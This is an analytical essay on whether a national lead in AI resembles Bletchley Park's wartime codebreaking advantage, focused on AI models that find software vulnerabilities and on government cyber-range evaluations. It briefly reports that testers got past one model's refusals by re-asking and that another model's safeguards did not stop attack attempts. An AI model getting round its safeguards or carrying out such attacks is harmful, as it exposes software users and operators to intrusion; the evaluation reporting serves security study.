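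### Why a lead might pay off quickly

Bombes could find keys but not design better bombes, whereas AI systems already help with research, including research on AI. Some writers therefore expect a country's lead in AI to grow. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) cite two essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, on how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage.

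A lead of a given number of months in AI could become more valuable if progress speeds up. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, a developer six months ahead of its rival has a model that can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. Task length is not a measure of military power, however.

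Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical military example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The last of twelve planned American nuclear-armed submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, and those submarines deter an attack only if an enemy cannot find them.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, explain how such a breakthrough might happen. They consider problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as codebreaking. A team of six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, costs $1.44 million a year. If very efficient, it might produce one promising idea a year for factoring, the problem of splitting a large number into primes, on which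 much modern encryption depends. They estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the automated search would be more cost-effective even if each attempt were four million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

The bombe worked in a similar way, quickly rejecting hundreds of thousands of wrong settings to find the right one. But when the crib was correct, Turing knew that the right setting was among those the machine would test. Nobody knows whether a fast factoring method for ordinary computers exists, and if it doesn't, even a million attempts won't find one. A method for detecting submarines would also need trials at sea, and then enough sensors, ships and aircraft to cover the ocean.

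Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises a more sweeping possibility, though it does not forecast it: a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, might provide a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable enemy command systems. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they noted that a country that made one would try to hide it.

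### Why it might take years

People who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread as electricity did, slowly and with much reorganisation. Pruet and colleagues think governments may be using AI much as factories first used electric motors, as a direct substitute for the old source of power. They roughly estimate that AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Either that output is not good enough to change the foundations of national power, or nobody has worked out how to use it.

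Many of the senior national security figures interviewed thought the decisive question was whether armed forces could absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he recalled that when the personal computer appeared, his law firm saw it as a better word processor. He thinks the armed forces make the same mistake when they plan to use AI to help pilots or analysts without changing their jobs.

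Private firms that fail to adapt can go out of business, but, as Danzig put it, nobody is "generating alternative Navies". He also told ChinaTalk that the American services give too little weight to cyber operations because each has its own domain to promote and none exists mainly for cyberspace. Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and joined the interview, described a lesser failure, in which officials would agree that AI was a very big deal and then propose using it to speed up one existing process by 30 per cent within 18 months.

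A technical lead needs data as well as people to be militarily useful. Goldman and Grossman (2026), a cyber strategist at the NSA and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, call the race to deploy military AI "the wrong race". They want armed forces to seek what they call analytic superiority, the combined ability to gather and process data, build models from it and get them into military systems. Bletchley's card indexes played a part comparable to that of data in military AI.

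Danzig thinks AI could bring changes on the scale of the move from feudalism to capitalism in less than a decade, and he does not advocate waiting. He also thinks that whoever first uses AI to attack and defend software gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". The two sides therefore disagree more about how long the surrounding work takes than about how powerful the technology is. Advocates of a fast payoff are most convincing about problems that one discovery would solve, and their opponents about anything that requires a large institution to change its habits.

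### Five features of the wartime case

Bletchley's success at sea depended on five features that can also be looked for in AI. The codebreakers had a very valuable target, and the Admiralty already had the complementary capabilities it needed. The enemy did not know about the codebreaking, and the British were able to keep it secret. Commanders also had forces that could act on the intelligence.

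| Feature | Bletchley and the U-boats | AI that finds software flaws | A general lead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valuable target | Yes, the U-boats' radio orders | Partly: a few programs run on most computers, but they contain many separate flaws | No |
| Complements in place | Yes, for rerouting convoys | Yes, in a few intelligence agencies and large companies | Different for each task and often missing |
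| Unaware enemy | Yes | Unaware of a particular flaw, but aware that such tools exist | No |
| A secret that can be kept | Yes, until the 1970s | Until someone else finds the flaw or the maker fixes it | Hardly at all |
| Forces able to act | Yes for diverting convoys, only later for hunting U-boats | Yes for spying, less clearly for battle | Varies |

Counting the features that an AI lead shares with Bletchley Park would be misleading, because the absence of one can cancel the benefit of the others. In early 1942, for example, the British could read about Italian convoys in decrypted messages but had lost most of their means of attacking them from Malta.

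### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers did not intend. An exploit is a way to use that mistake, and a patch corrects it. Governments have collected undisclosed vulnerabilities for years because an exploit for a widely used program can give them access to many computers.

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not built specially for cyber work. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that it was by far the best automated system for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and close to the very best human experts. It found flaws in code that all the main operating systems and browsers use, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Michael Sulmeyer, a former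 Pentagon cyber policy official, described calling a developer of some of this software and hearing only silence. Buchanan advises Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but the old flaws are evidence independent of his opinion.

This closely resembles Enigma, where a new kind of search also found a weakness that had been there all along. German experts had counted the settings and concluded that their cipher was safe, while programmers had relied on millions of automated tests and decades of experts reading the code.

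Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested that a state with sole access to Mythos might enjoy something like the U-boats' "happy times" of 1942, when they sank unescorted ships off the American coast. Sulmeyer agreed that if only the attacker knew about a problem, it would be "pretty open season". The comparison is useful because the U-boats owed much of their success there to America's lack of preparation.

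Buchanan would expect a state with such a tool to use it quietly. It would break in through flaws nobody else knew about, keep its access and collect information rather than cause blackouts. Ultra's cover rules were based on much the same reasoning. An intruder may keep access for years by only reading messages, but shutting down a power station would give investigators a reason to look for the flaw.

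Quiet use also avoids the need for other forces. A government can act on stolen plans through diplomacy or by moving its own troops, but winning a battle with a cyber attack is harder. Sulmeyer described the attack on the satellite company Viasat as, in some sense, the opening shot of Russia's war in Ukraine, and said the attackers never really followed it up. He speculated that Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage if Russia did not have it.

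### The race between exploit and patch

Sulmeyer describes success in cyberspace as a race. Attackers try to use a flaw after learning of it, while defenders try to find it, fix it and install the fix on as many computers as possible. The Germans were hardly in such a race, since they did not know that Enigma needed fixing.

Another difference makes it harder to justify keeping a software flaw secret. British forces did not use Enigma, so Britain could keep its weaknesses secret without exposing its own messages, and disclosing them would have helped the Germans repair it. But both sides use common browsers, so a government that keeps a browser flaw secret for spying leaves its own hospitals and banks open to anyone else who finds it. American officials use the vulnerabilities equities process to weigh these interests and decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw. Anthropic responded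 to Mythos's discoveries with Project Glasswing, which helps makers repair flaws and which ChinaTalk describes as an attempt to build a private version of that process.

Secret flaws are likely to become unusable sooner if a rival has a similar tool for finding them. Suppose that each month there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else will find and fix a given flaw. After six months, the flaw has a 53 per cent chance of still being usable. If defenders get a comparable model and the monthly chance rises to 30 per cent, that figure falls to 12 per cent. An attacker holding twenty such flaws would still have a 92 per cent chance that at least one worked, if the discoveries were independent. They probably would not be, because a model that can find one of the flaws may find many of the others at the same time. The attacker's position therefore depends heavily on whether defenders search the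 same code with the same sort of tool.

By October 2026 defenders seem to have been searching hard for vulnerabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reported on 30 October that a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October", and that some people saw it as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess was that work behind the scenes to patch the internet had accelerated, and he took reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

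A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed within days. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor guide because the industry has always suffered hacks. Public disclosures are also a poor measure of what spies are doing, since they record only the flaws that someone decided to report. The disclosures suggest that the race has become faster, but they don't show who is winning.

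### How long the lead lasted

AISI's tests give an unusually direct measure of how long one developer stayed ahead. The tests use simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, completed an average of 16 steps.

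| Published | Model and developer | Complete attacks | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 steps |

OpenAI matched Anthropic's ability to complete the attack within weeks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 matters because Moonshot planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download it and run it privately. Britain's AISI and its American government counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together (CAISI, 2026).

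With so few runs, the difference between one success in ten and three could easily be chance, but the other results also show a gap between the models. Mythos Preview got five steps further on average in April, and by July the most capable American models were averaging 28.5 steps. CAISI also used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2 per cent. The leading models produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 produced it for none.

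In the same month AISI estimated the usual lag by matching each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that it most resembled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports these comparisons:

- On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched one released five months earlier.
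- On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a weaker Claude model that was seven months old.

This gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance. It regards the network results as weaker evidence, since they come from fewer tests. The estimate describes how long rivals took to match the models of late 2025 and early 2026, and AISI warns that it does not predict how soon they will match Mythos's leap. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026.

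All these results come from networks that were easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody was defending them, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had ensured there was a route to full control. AISI concluded from its April test that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The tests are therefore better evidence of how models compare with each other than of what any of them could do in a war.

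### When a lead of six months is enough

The wartime delays help to show what such a gap is worth. If the leader needs D months to put a new tool to use, and a rival gets the same tool L months later and needs R months, the leader benefits first by:

head start = L + R − D

Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. If the leader takes one month to adapt, as the Admiralty did with the U-boat decrypts, and the rival takes ten, as the British did with the air force key, the leader starts to benefit 15 months before the rival. If the delays are swapped, the rival starts to benefit three months before the leader. A lead measured in months can therefore matter less than differences in organisation. Bletchley's own lead lasted for years, which gave the army time to learn.

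A developer might stay six months ahead indefinitely by releasing better models before its rivals catch up. If staff can switch to each new model without retraining, their organisation does most of the work of adapting only once. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of completed attacks within about a month, with no change of product. An intelligence agency already using the first version could presumably have used the second at once, much as Bletchley's customers benefited from each improvement in speed without changing their procedures. A permanent short lead would then be worth a good deal, but mainly to organisations that were ready to use it.

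A head start does not help once the target has changed. If defenders patch a flaw in month two, it no longer matters when a rival would have found it. AISI therefore describes the gap between closed and open models mainly as preparation time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before others get similar tools.

### Why a general lead fits less well

A country ahead in AI as a whole would have a somewhat better tool for thousands of jobs, from scheduling aircraft maintenance to designing drugs, rather than a single equivalent of the U-boat cipher. Each job also needs its own supporting resources, such as accurate parts records for a maintenance office or laboratories and clinical trials for a drug company. Even decrypts, a single product, required different arrangements at the Admiralty, in Cairo and at army headquarters in Normandy, and these took different lengths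 of time to become effective. The gains from a general technology would arrive one task at a time, so they would probably appear as a gradual rise rather than a sudden change like the fall in sinkings in July 1941.

Government departments also find a general tool awkward to buy. Collins told ChinaTalk that departments were used to commissioning a separate system for each purpose, but a single large model serves many purposes, so offices have to pool their money. Danzig largely agreed, but pointed out that governments mostly need computing power to run existing models, which takes much less computing power than creating them.

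Ownership is another difference. The British government owned the bombes and Colossus, employed or commanded the people who ran them, and decided who could see the results. An AI company can be well ahead while its own government is still negotiating access. Keast-Butler said that "the days of state-owned supercomputers like Colossus are long gone" and described GCHQ's new partnerships with AI companies. When Schneider asked whether the US government could use Mythos, Buchanan did not know what had been agreed. In 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that the American national security agencies had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, mainly because they lacked suitable computers and a flexible way of buying access.

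Companies also want customers, so they announce what their models can do and sell access to them. AISI publishes test results that let anyone follow the leader's progress. Unlike the Germans, a rival today can see what is possible and direct its research accordingly, and it may be able to download a model nearly as good.

The copies are also cheap to run. According to AISI's July figures, a full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also performed worst, so its price overstates the savings, but a rival with a slightly less capable model could afford many more attempts.

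A general lead still matters. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-term economic growth have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. They mention the marine chronometer, which let European navies find their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them. Such changes took decades. Bletchley is a poor guide to this sort of advantage because its effects depended on winning particular encounters within days, and its value ended with the war.

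### Could AI supply its own complements?

The delays may be shorter than the historical ones if AI can do some of the surrounding work. Bletchley needed people to translate decrypts, keep the indexes and write the reports, and language models can do much of this. Keast-Butler said that GCHQ was already using advanced AI to translate foreign languages and pick out important items from large quantities of data. She also announced a blueprint for a national cyber defence system that would respond at machine speed using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions without waiting for instructions.

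The same is true of hacking. Buchanan and his colleagues concluded in 2019 and 2020 that AI could in theory help at every stage of a cyber operation, from finding a target to getting the data out. The simulated networks test this directly, because a model must carry out dozens of linked steps and recover from its own failures. A state without many skilled hackers might therefore buy a model that replaces some of them, whereas no machine in 1941 could have replaced Rodger Winn and his submarine plot.

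This weakens the argument from history, but less than it appears to. Bletchley built some complements fairly quickly, including translation and indexing. Ships, aircraft, legal authority and trust took longer, and a model cannot supply ships and aircraft or decide who may deploy them. One of the experts interviewed for the OpenAI paper said of the armed forces, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Montgomery had such a gap after El Alamein, and he might have believed a machine's summary even less than the decrypts.

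If an AI model supplies its own complements, whoever obtains the next model gets them too. In the formula above, D shrinks for the leader, but R also shrinks for the rival. The length of the technical lead would then matter more and the quality of the organisation less, which is nearly the opposite of what happened at Bletchley.

### Can the leader keep it to itself?

The other reply is that the owner of a powerful model does not have to give everyone full access to it. A company can restrict access to selected customers, block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. CAISI tested the leading American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, and noted that the public versions had them switched on. A government could in principle have the full model while its rivals had a restricted one, which would be closer to Bletchley's position than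 an ordinary commercial release is.

Restrictions of this kind apply only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies or monitor what people do with them, and users can often undo training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A restriction on the best closed model therefore protects its lead only for about as long as open models take to catch up.

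Restricting access also slows those who could use the model for defence. The wartime rules had a similar drawback, since corps and division commanders who might have used Ultra never saw it. In 1941 Britain could accept this because an unread decrypt did not make British ships easier to sink. A company that finds thousands of flaws and shares its tool with only a few organisations leaves everyone else running the faulty code. It has to widen access, or at least distribute fixes, before someone with an open model finds the same flaws.
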